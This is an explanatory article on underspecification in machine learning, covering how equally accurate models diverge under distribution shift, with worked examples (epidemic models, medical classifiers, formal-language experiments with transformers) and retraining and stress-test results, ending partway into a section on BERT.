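# Underspecification: how equally accurate models come to behave differently under distribution shift

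## What underspecification is

Underspecification is a property of the procedures that produce machine-learning models. A procedure has it when it could return many different models that do equally well on the usual tests yet behave differently on inputs of another kind. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem this name in a paper that first circulated in 2020, and they identified it as a key reason why systems that pass validation go on to misbehave in use. (Some work on language models, such as *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), uses the same word for a prompt whose instruction is incomplete or ambiguous, which is a different matter.)

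A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. An image classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into a label, and a language model turns text into probabilities for the next word. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a set of examples. Developers also choose the architecture (the form of the function), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), how long to train and which candidate model to keep. The training pipeline is the whole procedure from data to finished model, including the validation at the end.

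The pipeline sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples at random. A computer generates both from a single number, the seed. Repeating a run (one execution of the pipeline) with the same seed should produce nearly the same model, apart from small hardware effects, while changing the seed produces a different one. Designers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, so varying the seed is a useful test. If a behaviour changes with the seed, the designers' deliberate choices were not enough to determine it.

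To validate a model, practitioners set aside a random portion of the examples before training, then measure the model's average error on them, called the held-out loss. This guards against memorisation, since a model that had merely stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, called the training distribution, so a low held-out loss is evidence only about the average error on more data from that source. Data from that source are called in-distribution, and all other data out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it later receives. For example, an eye clinic that buys a new type of camera creates a distribution shift for any model that reads its retinal images.

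Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) give a simple example in *Predicting is not Understanding*. In many photo collections, birds appear in natural settings and cars in cities, so a classifier can often get the label right from either the shape of the object or the background. If these two rules agree on nearly every picture in the collection, they have the same held-out loss, but they give different labels to a picture of a bird in a street. A stress test evaluates a model on inputs like this, chosen to reveal which rule it follows when ordinary test data cannot.

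D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when its near-optimal set, F*, has many members. F is the set of all functions that the architecture can express, and R(f) is the expected loss of a function f on the training distribution. F* contains the functions in F that the pipeline could return and whose R(f) is practically as low as the best. Having many such functions is a problem only if they disagree where people intend to use the model. Deciding what counts as "practically as low" takes some judgement. On a test set of 10,000 images, two classifiers with accuracies of 76.0% and 76.1% differ by ten correct predictions, which is well within chance, and most practitioners would treat them as equivalent.

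*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plainer account on Google Research's blog, describes a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For example, someone building a bird classifier wants it to recognize birds by shape, but the pipeline enforces only accuracy on the photo collection. Whether the classifier relies on shape then depends on the random seed and on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

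### The epidemic example

Neural networks have too many weights for anyone to inspect the near-optimal set directly, so D'Amour and colleagues also use an epidemic forecasting model with only two parameters.

The standard SIR model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infectious or removed (recovered and immune, or dead). One parameter, β, is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The other, D, is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Each day, the number of new infections per infectious person is β times the susceptible share of the population, and a fraction 1/D of the infectious group is removed. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so the infectious group grows exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D.

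Suppose a health office has daily counts of infectious people for the first twenty days, and the counts grow at a rate of 0.3 a day, doubling every 2.3 days. Fitting the model means finding a transmission rate β and an infection duration D such that β − 1/D = 0.3. A one-day infection with β = 1.3 satisfies the equation, and so does a twenty-day infection with β = 0.35. Starting from one case in a city of a million, both lead to about 400 infectious people on day 20, and the two predictions differ by roughly three people. If the office had withheld five of the twenty days at random for validation, both fits would have passed. The near-optimal set is in effect the curve β = 0.3 + 1/D, and the point a fitting program returns can depend on where it started its search.

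The later course of the epidemic depends on a different combination of the two numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0 = β × D, is the average number of people whom one infectious person infects while everyone else is susceptible. Schaback (2020), in *On COVID-19 Modelling*, warns that the ratio of successive case counts gives only β − 1/D and is not a correct way to estimate R0. But R0 determines the height of the peak, which Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, derive from a quantity that stays constant through the outbreak. If S and I are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, and the outbreak began from very few cases, then S + I − (ln S)/R0 is always 1. The infectious share is largest when S has fallen to 1/R0, so the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0.

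| | One-day infection | Twenty-day infection |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| D (days) | 1 | 20 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R0 | 1.3 | 7 |
| Share infectious at the peak | 3% | 58% |
| Share infected by the end | 42% | 99.9% |
| Early growth rate if β falls by a quarter | −0.03 | +0.21 |

The bottom row represents a small distribution shift. If the city closes its schools and β falls by a quarter, one fitted model predicts that the outbreak will die out, and the other predicts that it will keep doubling about every three days. The original counts give no reason to prefer either forecast.

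More counts from the same early weeks would make the 0.3 more precise but would barely help the office tell the pairs of β and D apart. For that, the office needs a different kind of information, such as a record of how long patients stay infectious, which would give D directly and let the office calculate β. The percentages are illustrative, because the SIR model assumes that people mix evenly, that immunity lasts, and that people can pass on the infection as soon as they catch it.

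### Structural conflict

Some models fail under distribution shift because the pipeline consistently produces the wrong behaviour, rather than leaving their behaviour undetermined. This happens when the most accurate model on the training distribution has to rely on a misleading feature. D'Amour and colleagues treat this structural conflict as a separate failure from underspecification.

In the standard medical example, described in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that physicians could decide whom to admit to hospital. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1). A rule-learning program trained on the same records produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk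 of death. The rule held in the records because physicians tended to give patients with known asthma more care, and fewer of them died. To the extent that other entries in a patient's record do not make up for leaving out asthma, a model that ignored it would predict the recorded deaths less accurately, so every model in the near-optimal set shares the dangerous rule and retraining cannot remove it. The physicians needed to know the risk of death if all patients received the same care, but the models were trained to predict the recorded deaths.

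Surgical ink on skin is a harder case to classify. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a neural network for recognising melanoma that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without surgeons' violet pen marks. The network correctly identified 84.1% of the benign moles as benign in the unmarked photographs, but only 45.8% in the marked ones. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the figure rose to 97.2%. They suspected that ink had appeared more often on melanomas than on benign moles in the training images.

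If so, it still matters whether the ink improved predictions even for a model that had extracted everything it could from the mole itself. If it did, the most accurate model uses the ink, and the conflict is structural, which is how D'Amour and colleagues present the case. If the mole alone was enough, the ink was redundant, like the woods behind the bird, and an equally accurate model could have done without it. The experiment shows that this network responded to ink, but since it involved only one network, it doesn't show whether every accurate network trained on those images would have done the same.

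Retraining gives evidence about whether a failure comes from structural conflict or underspecification. Researchers can run the pipeline many times, changing only the seed, check that the models have practically equal held-out loss, and stress-test each one. Under structural conflict, a model needs the misleading feature to reach a low held-out loss, so all the models fail to about the same degree. In an underspecified pipeline, a model can reach a low loss with or without that feature. Small random differences early in training can then lead the runs to different near-optimal models, whose stress-test scores vary more than their held-out scores. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of variation in every field they examined, from image recognition to medical genomics.

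Scatter between runs is strong evidence of underspecification, but agreement is only weak evidence against it. If the health office always began its search at D = 5, it would get nearly the same answer every time and might consider the question settled, even though the rest of the curve fitted just as well. A similar problem can occur with neural networks. Teney and colleagues note that different initial weights do not always produce appreciably different models, and they had to add a term to the training loss to make their models differ. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues regard retraining as a conservative indicator that can miss real ambiguity.

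The distinction also affects how much fixing a model reduces its accuracy. If designers stop a pneumonia model from using asthma, it will predict the deaths in the records less accurately. When the pipeline is underspecified, the near-optimal set may already contain a model that behaves as they want, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that an added requirement then need not reduce held-out accuracy.

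### The Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew well before deep learning that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but tell very different stories about it. His simplest example is a linear regression that may use any five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He printed three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. An analyst who wanted to know which variables matter would get a different answer from each equation.

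Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from new random weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) remarks that this was a small version of his own team's retraining study, which he noticed only after they had finished.

Breiman worried that, with so many good models, no single one could safely explain how nature produced the data. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, looked instead at what this means for individual decisions. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same cases. They measure it by discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that could change if the chosen model were swapped for a single competitor, and by ambiguity,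 the share of cases for which at least one competitor gives a different prediction. In COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, they found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that disagreed with it about more than 17% of the people. For 44% of the people, the prediction of whether they would reoffend depended on which competing model was used.

Those conflicts concern people in the dataset itself. Teney and colleagues note that predictive multiplicity is about in-distribution cases, and that the Rashomon effect, which they call almost synonymous with underspecification, makes no reference to out-of-distribution data. The difference becomes important as models improve. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the difference in error tolerated between competing models. If two models are each wrong about 1% of the cases, they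 can disagree on at most 2% of them. This bound covers only the cases on which the errors were measured, so two classifiers that label every held-out photograph correctly can still disagree about every bird in a street if the held-out set contains no such scenes. D'Amour reports that the remaining ambiguity grew over the past decade, as larger and more flexible networks turned out to have many more ways of predicting well on a test set than researchers had first imagined.

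## Why a low held-out loss does not fix behaviour on rare prompts

A language model's held-out loss is a sum with one term for every possible prompt, weighted by the probability that a document begins with that prompt. If a prompt almost never occurs in the training distribution, the model's behaviour after it has almost no effect on the loss, so two models with nearly the same loss can respond to it quite differently.

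Let p be the training distribution, here the true distribution over documents, and let q be the model. A document is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each prefix h (the tokens so far), the model gives a probability q(x | h) to every possible next token x. The product of these probabilities along a document is the document's probability under q, and the loss is the average of −log q over documents drawn from p. This loss is the sum of the entropy of p, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over documents drawn from p, and it is zero only if q gives every possible document its true probability.

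Since p and q are both products along the document, log(p/q) is a sum with one term per token. Averaging these terms and grouping the ones that follow the same prefix gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₕ p(h) × KL( p(· | h) ‖ q(· | h) )

Here p(h) is the probability that a document begins with h, and the second factor measures how far the model's next-token predictions after h are from the true ones. Suppose the next token after some prefix is certain, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence after that prefix is log 100, or about 4.6. This mistake adds 2.3 to the loss if half of all documents begin with the prefix, but only 0.0000046 if one in a million does.

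A prefix with probability zero adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model predicts after it. The true distribution doesn't define a next-token probability there, since calculating one would mean dividing by zero. But a neural network outputs next-token probabilities after any text, including this prefix. Its behaviour there is non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data from the distribution would not determine it.

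### Rare prompts and rare kinds of prompt

Most prompts that people worry about have a small but nonzero probability. For example, a prompt that begins one document in a trillion (10⁻¹²) has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a held-out set of a million documents, so the evaluation will almost certainly not test what the model writes after it. Two models that differ only after this prompt will get the same score on any held-out set that lacks it. The training set is unlikely to help either, since ten billion documents would have only about a 1% chance of including the prompt.

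This argument seems too broad, because almost every long prompt is rare. If each token in an ordinary paragraph has a probability of about one in eight given the preceding text, a particular 100-token paragraph has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, far below one in a trillion. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) estimates that almost all sequences of 23 or more tokens in new human writing should be absent from the training data if no text was copied between the two. Held-out loss therefore already measures how well models predict strings they have never seen, and they do well on it.

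The effect of a difference between two models on held-out loss depends on the total probability of all the prompts on which they differ. Each ordinary English question is rare, but together they make up a noticeable share of the held-out text, so a model that answered them badly would have a higher loss. A model that gave bad answers only to questions written in an obscure cipher could still have an excellent loss, because such prompts are rare even as a group. By the chain rule, changing a model's predictions on a group of prefixes changes the KL divergence by no more than the group's total weight times the largest change in divergence after any one prefix in the group.

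### Three kinds of non-identifiability

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers need to explain more about language models than why their test loss is low. Large models trained on huge datasets already come close to the lowest possible loss, and many different models would come equally close. Reizinger and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the loss can fail to determine a single model.

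*Functional non-identifiability* means that two models can assign the same probability to every document that could occur and still complete a zero-probability prefix differently.

*ε-non-identifiability* covers prefixes that are possible but very unlikely. In this case only one distribution has the lowest loss, but no real training run reaches it exactly. A property of the true distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if some other distribution lacks the property but has a KL divergence from p of at most ε, a small positive number.

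*Parameter non-identifiability* means that different weights can compute the same function. Models with these weights give identical answers to every prompt, common or rare, but further training may change them in different ways. In an experiment that Reizinger and colleagues cite, researchers embedded a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) in a larger one without changing the small model's predictions. The combined model had the same pretraining loss as a large transformer trained normally, but after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), their accuracies differed by 10%. Models can also differ internally. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with a small KL divergence between them but very dissimilar representations.

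### An experiment with two letters

To show functional non-identifiability in practice, Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language called aⁿbⁿ. A string belongs to the language if it obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. Examples are ab, aabb and aaabbb. The training data contained every string in the language of up to 256 letters.

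The researchers then gave the models prompts that already break the ordering rule or make it impossible to satisfy. For instance, no string in the language begins with abaa, so this prompt has probability zero. A model can still make the number of a's and b's equal by adding two b's and stopping. They called this *rule extrapolation* and tested it on every eight-letter prompt that no continuation could turn into a valid string.

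Over 20 seeds, the normally trained models equalised the letters in 43.7% of cases on average, with individual runs ranging from 33.9% to 62.9%. Two other groups of models had an additional training loss on completions of invalid prompts. This loss trained the "oracle" group to complete them with equal numbers of a's and b's, and the "adversarial" group to end up with one letter too many.

| Training | Validation loss | Letters equalised after invalid prompts | Range across runs |
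|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses differ slightly, and the models with the lowest loss happen to extrapolate best. The loss formula does not explain this pattern, because invalid prompts contribute nothing to the loss. In a later experiment, the order was reversed.

Of the 256 possible eight-letter prompts, 251 are invalid, and 69 of those already contain four a's and four b's. A model that always stopped immediately would therefore score 27.5%, which makes the 43.7% less impressive. Still, the normal models scored above 27.5% without any training on such prompts.

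The experiment shows that this architecture can represent very different behaviours with almost the same loss, and that gradient descent can find them when the training data include the right extra examples. It does not show that normal training would find them. Every normal run scored above all the adversarial runs and below all the oracle runs, so normal training produced only part of the range of behaviour that the loss allows.

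In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with five architectures and six artificial languages, using five seeds for each combination. They trained transformers, LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory), xLSTMs (a newer version of the LSTM) and Mamba, which also carries a running summary of the text. They also trained a simple linear model, but it could not learn the languages. One language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. For this language, they started the invalid prompts with a closing round bracket and tested whether the model still paired the square brackets correctly.

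| Architecture | Test loss, aⁿbⁿ | Rule extrapolation, aⁿbⁿ | Test loss, brackets | Rule extrapolation, brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% | 0.273 | 98% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 44% | 0.273 | 69% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% | 0.266 | 54% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% | 0.277 | 64% |
| Random letters or brackets | – | 15% | – | 13% |

On aⁿbⁿ, the transformer had the highest loss of the four models but the best rule extrapolation. Mamba's rule extrapolation, at 30%, was little better than that of a model that always stops immediately. In the bracket language, the transformer and the LSTM both followed the square-bracket rule about 96% of the time on valid prompts, but on invalid prompts the transformer followed it almost always and the LSTM only about half the time. The transformer did worse than the LSTM on strings of b's followed by an even number of a's. After invalid prompts,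 the LSTM always kept the number of a's even, while the transformer did so only 7% of the time, though it also failed on most valid prompts.

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 43.7%, because Mészáros and colleagues reported the highest accuracies rather than the final ones. The scores also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for the transformer on aⁿbⁿ and 21 for the LSTM.

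Models may respond to rare prompts by extending the simplest explanation of their training data. Researchers who trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's found that it first learned to put a's before b's, which they consider the simpler rule, and only later learned to match the numbers. They also describe an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Enough data would eventually outweigh the starting weights on prompts that the data cover. On prompts with zero probability under the training distribution, the starting weights continue to matter however much data the learner receives, because explanations that fit the data equally well can still disagree there. Real networks may have a similar preference for simplicity, but K is impossible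 to compute in general, and the order in which a transformer learned two rules is only indirect evidence.

### In-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American, Mozart was", a model with this ability continues with a nationality. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still get such a prompt wrong.

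The argument starts from an earlier theory of how next-token prediction could produce in-context learning. In this theory, each training document has a hidden concept, such as nationality, which sets the probabilities of the random process that generates its tokens. If a model has learned the resulting distribution p exactly, a prompt with enough examples reveals the concept, and the model's most likely answer is correct.

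The proof constructs a second distribution q that matches p except in its answers to prompts made of n examples. Let a₁ be the probability that p assigns to the most likely answer after such a prompt, which is the correct one, and a₂ the probability it assigns to the second most likely. In q, the correct answer has probability (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and the runner-up has probability (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2, where δ is tiny. The two probabilities still sum to a₁ + a₂, but the wrong answer is now slightly more likely than the correct one.

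The correct answer loses at most about half its probability, so the divergence after the prompt is at most about log 2, or 0.69. By the chain rule, the total KL divergence is at most 0.69 times the probability that a document has the form of an n-example prompt. This form requires a separator to appear n times in a row at exactly regular intervals. Under the theory's assumptions, each appearance has probability at most c, a constant below 1, so the whole pattern has probability at most cⁿ. If c is 0.5 and the prompt has 20 examples, the altered model's loss is less than a millionth above the minimum.

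As stated, the result gives a different altered model for each n, and each model fails at only one prompt length. The chain rule gives a stronger version, in which a single model's answers are altered at every length from n upwards. The total increase in loss is at most 0.69cⁿ/(1 − c), which also shrinks towards zero as n grows. Even this model would learn from prompts with fewer examples, and it would be strange for a model to predict text perfectly except after a long list of examples. Real language models do learn in context, even though their loss is never quite the lowest possible. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that inductive bias must be responsible, and compare it to a prior distribution over models, because training reaches some of the models that fit much more often than others.

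### Small shifts that harm only one model

The examples so far depend on prompts that rarely or never appear in the training distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a network whose behaviour can change when every input shifts slightly in a particular direction.

The network computes f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx). The first layer multiplies the input x, a list of d numbers, by a random matrix W and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to produce N features. Training adjusts only θ, the weights that combine the features into a prediction. The correct answer is a linear function of x. If there are more features than training examples, many choices of θ fit the examples perfectly. The pipeline takes the one with the smallest norm (vector length), which is also the one gradient descent finds when θ starts at zero.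 Drawing a new W is like changing the seed.

When d, N and the number of training examples all grow in fixed proportion, the held-out error approaches the same value for almost every W. Yet the predictions of two models with different W are nearly as uncorrelated as their shared accuracy allows. D'Amour and colleagues chose one model and calculated a vector, much shorter than a typical input, that roughly tripled the model's error when added to every test input. The same shift barely affected a second model with an independently drawn W. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs agreed with the formulas.

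Each model therefore has its own weak direction, which its held-out error does not reveal. A strong inductive bias doesn't solve the problem, because the pipeline is always biased toward the smallest θ but combines different features each time. However, this is a worst-case result. D'Amour and colleagues designed the shift using the weights of the model they wanted to harm, and a natural shift may not align with any one model's weak direction. The first layer of a real network also learns from the data, which could make different runs more alike.

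### Shared weights

Both the in-context learning proof and the one-in-a-trillion example assume we can change a model's response to a few prompts without changing its other responses. Training can't easily do this because a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its predictions on one text also changes its predictions on others. A function that predicts perfectly except after one rare kind of prompt may fit the data, but training may be very unlikely to produce it.

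In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that a model's responses to different prompts are strongly connected. They made a large table of a model's predictions, with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. Each row was close to a weighted sum of a limited number of other rows, so the table could be summarised much more briefly than if the responses were unrelated. In one test, they expressed each of 50 Wikipedia prompts as a combination of nonsense prompts made by shuffling tokens. By combining the model's predictions after the nonsense prompts, they could generate continuations that generally reflected the content of the original prompt. The structure was absent before training and appeared early in pretraining, so it isn't simply a consequence of the architecture.

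This is evidence against treating each prompt as a separate case. But to find the right combination for a prompt, Golowich and colleagues had to query the model on that same prompt, followed by nonsense text. The connections constrain the model's responses as a group, but we can't use them to predict its response to a new prompt before querying it.

Under stricter conditions, the connections can determine behaviour completely. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) considers a transformer learning a rule that another transformer of the same general kind can compute. If the learner matches the rule exactly on all strings up to some length C, it must also match it on every longer string, including strings that never occurred in training. The proof builds a simple machine that reads a string letter by letter and enters a special state if the two transformers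 disagree. Because the machine has limited depth, if any string led to the special state, some string no longer than C would too, and the learner already matches the rule on all of those.

The theorem's condition is much stronger than a low held-out loss. The learner has to be right on *every* string up to length C, including strings that the training distribution would never produce. The models trained on aⁿbⁿ had no data on strings such as abaabb, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The learners in such theorems also differ from real ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) uses an idealised learner because the dynamics of gradient-based training are hard to analyse. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, for a certain class of rules, a learner will eventually get longer inputs right if it fits successively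 longer examples and, among models with equally low loss, prefers those that keep a particular measure of their weights small.

Even when training reliably produces the same rule, that rule may be wrong. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies networks whose inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, with some combinations missing from the training data. It proves that, for several simple types of network, gradient descent finds the lowest-degree function that fits the data, which is roughly the one that multiplies the fewest inputs together. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ × x₂, but x₂ is +1 in every training example. The function x₁ fits just as well and has lower degree, so the network learns it. The network then gives the wrong answer whenever x₂ is −1, and retraining with another seed would not help.

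Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, identify a similar problem in models that reason step by step. A standard model can read everything it has written so far, while a recursive model solves each subtask in a separate context. The standard model can represent the recursive method, and on the training distribution it needs at most a constant factor more data than the recursive model. But it can also fit the data by relying on text outside the current subtask. A bias towards simplicity leads the model to learn this shortcut, which fails when the surrounding text changes.

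Sharing weights can also make some errors unavoidable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) considers a transformer that has to copy strings of 0s and 1s. For a wide class of transformers, changing one bit in a sufficiently long string barely changes the output. So if the model copies one long string with high confidence, it will produce that same string when a single bit of the input changes, and the copy will be wrong. This error hardly raises the average loss per bit. If the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives the changed bit's correct value a probability of one in a million, the mistake adds 13.8 to the total loss, or about 0.014 per bit. The paper reports this pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

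So measuring the loss on rare prompts directly would not always be enough. In a second experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved it every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, versions with a lower loss were nearly always more accurate (a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, meaning that versions with a higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses.

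Training can also produce better behaviour than the loss guarantees. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) examines whether sampling several responses from a model and keeping the best will yield a good answer. A low loss does not guarantee this in general. In one experiment, however, the trained model gave good responses enough probability for the method to work even though the KL divergence was large. The paper attributes this to a bias in next-token training.

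We can work out from the mathematics of the loss which models would pass a held-out test, but we need experiments to find out which of them a pipeline produces. Sometimes the range is narrow. For example, none of the normal runs on aⁿbⁿ behaved like the adversarial models. But sometimes the runs divide sharply. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared 79 small language models that had all learned to turn English statements into questions with perfect accuracy, and found two groups that applied different grammatical rules to new kinds of sentence.

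## Detecting underspecification by retraining and stress testing

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues turned retraining and stress testing into a step-by-step procedure and applied it to image classifiers, medical models and language models.

### The procedure

The researchers retrain a model several times, each time changing something that should not affect its quality, usually the random seed. For a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, they also varied the type of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. They trained three types with five seeds each, which gave them 15 models.

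Researchers then score every model on held-out data from the training distribution to confirm that the scores are practically equal. A model that scores clearly worse is outside the near-optimal set, and standard validation would have caught it anyway.

The next step is to run stress tests, which take three forms. A *stratified* test splits an ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the model's accuracy on each group. A *shifted* test measures average accuracy on data from another distribution, such as photographs with simulated snow. A *contrastive* test makes a specific change to individual inputs and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

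For the kidney model, the researchers altered the recorded time of day in the test data. Hospital staff usually took routine blood samples in the morning, but took extra samples at other times from patients who needed closer monitoring, so a model could treat the time of a sample as a sign that the staff were worried. This cue would help on records from the same hospitals but could mislead the model in a hospital with a different schedule.

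Stress-test scores can vary for several reasons, so D'Amour and colleagues make three checks before they attribute the variation to underspecification:

- **Size.** They compare the variation with the variation in held-out scores, or with the gaps between different architectures.
- **Predictability.** If held-out scores predict stress-test scores, the models were not really equal, and the researchers set too loose a standard for near-optimality. They usually measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
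- **Systematic differences.** They look for evidence that some models are consistently better at a certain kind of input, since a few lucky or unlucky answers could also make scores differ.

### Image classifiers

The main image experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network that was close to the best available at the time. All 30 started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights after training on another image collection. The copies differed only in the fine-tuning seed and in how the researchers set the new initial weights.

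One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as blur to the ImageNet validation photographs, here at the highest of five strengths. The other, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of each group of models, with the standard deviation between models, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
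|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the 50 ResNet-50 models varied about twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst models would be about 11 points apart on pixelated photographs, even though the average score there is below 20%. On the brightness test, the same models scored nearly the same. BiT was far more accurate on every test, but its scores varied more than ResNet-50's on contrast and ObjectNet, so a bigger network with more pretraining did not remove the problem.

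ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on any of the ImageNet-C tests, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. On ObjectNet, the BiT models that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.71). Among the ResNet-50 models, the rank correlation was 0.22, and its confidence interval included zero.

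To check whether the ObjectNet differences were systematic, the researchers calculated how much the scores would vary if errors fell randomly among the models. The actual scores varied more than this for both ResNet-50 (p = 0.002) and BiT (p < 0.001). On ImageNet, the variation was consistent with chance.

Average scores also hide many differences in individual answers. Two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs in the categories that ObjectNet covers, and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. For BiT, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. Part of this increase comes from lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because two models must agree when both are right but can choose different labels when both are wrong.

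### Medical images and genetic scores

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies with different random initial weights and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The difference was larger than chance would readily explain (one-sided p = 0.007), even after allowing for the noisier scores that smaller test sets give. The new camera's set had 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set.

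The researchers then compared the calibration of two of these models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. The two models' calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed risk could therefore refer quite different numbers of people depending on which model it received.

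The evidence from a skin-disease classifier is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues again used ten models and measured accuracy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. Accuracy varied more for type IV than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but variation for types II, III and V was consistent with chance. With four groups tested, one p-value this low is not very surprising, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

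The team found similar variation in polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Some variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which of them matters. Analysts therefore group correlated variants into clusters and use one variant from each. Which one they pick makes little difference to accuracy in the original population.

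The researchers built 1,000 such scores for pressure inside the eye, using data from British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database. Each score used a different selection of variants from the same clusters. All 1,000 were similarly accurate for other British participants, but their accuracy varied much more for participants in a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.135. A standard method for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice in the British group but no better in the other. A variant that doesn't itself affect eye pressure can still predict it well in a population where it usually occurs with one that does, but can predict it poorly where the two occur together less often.

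### Gender correlations in language models

For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times on each task, which gave 100 models per task.

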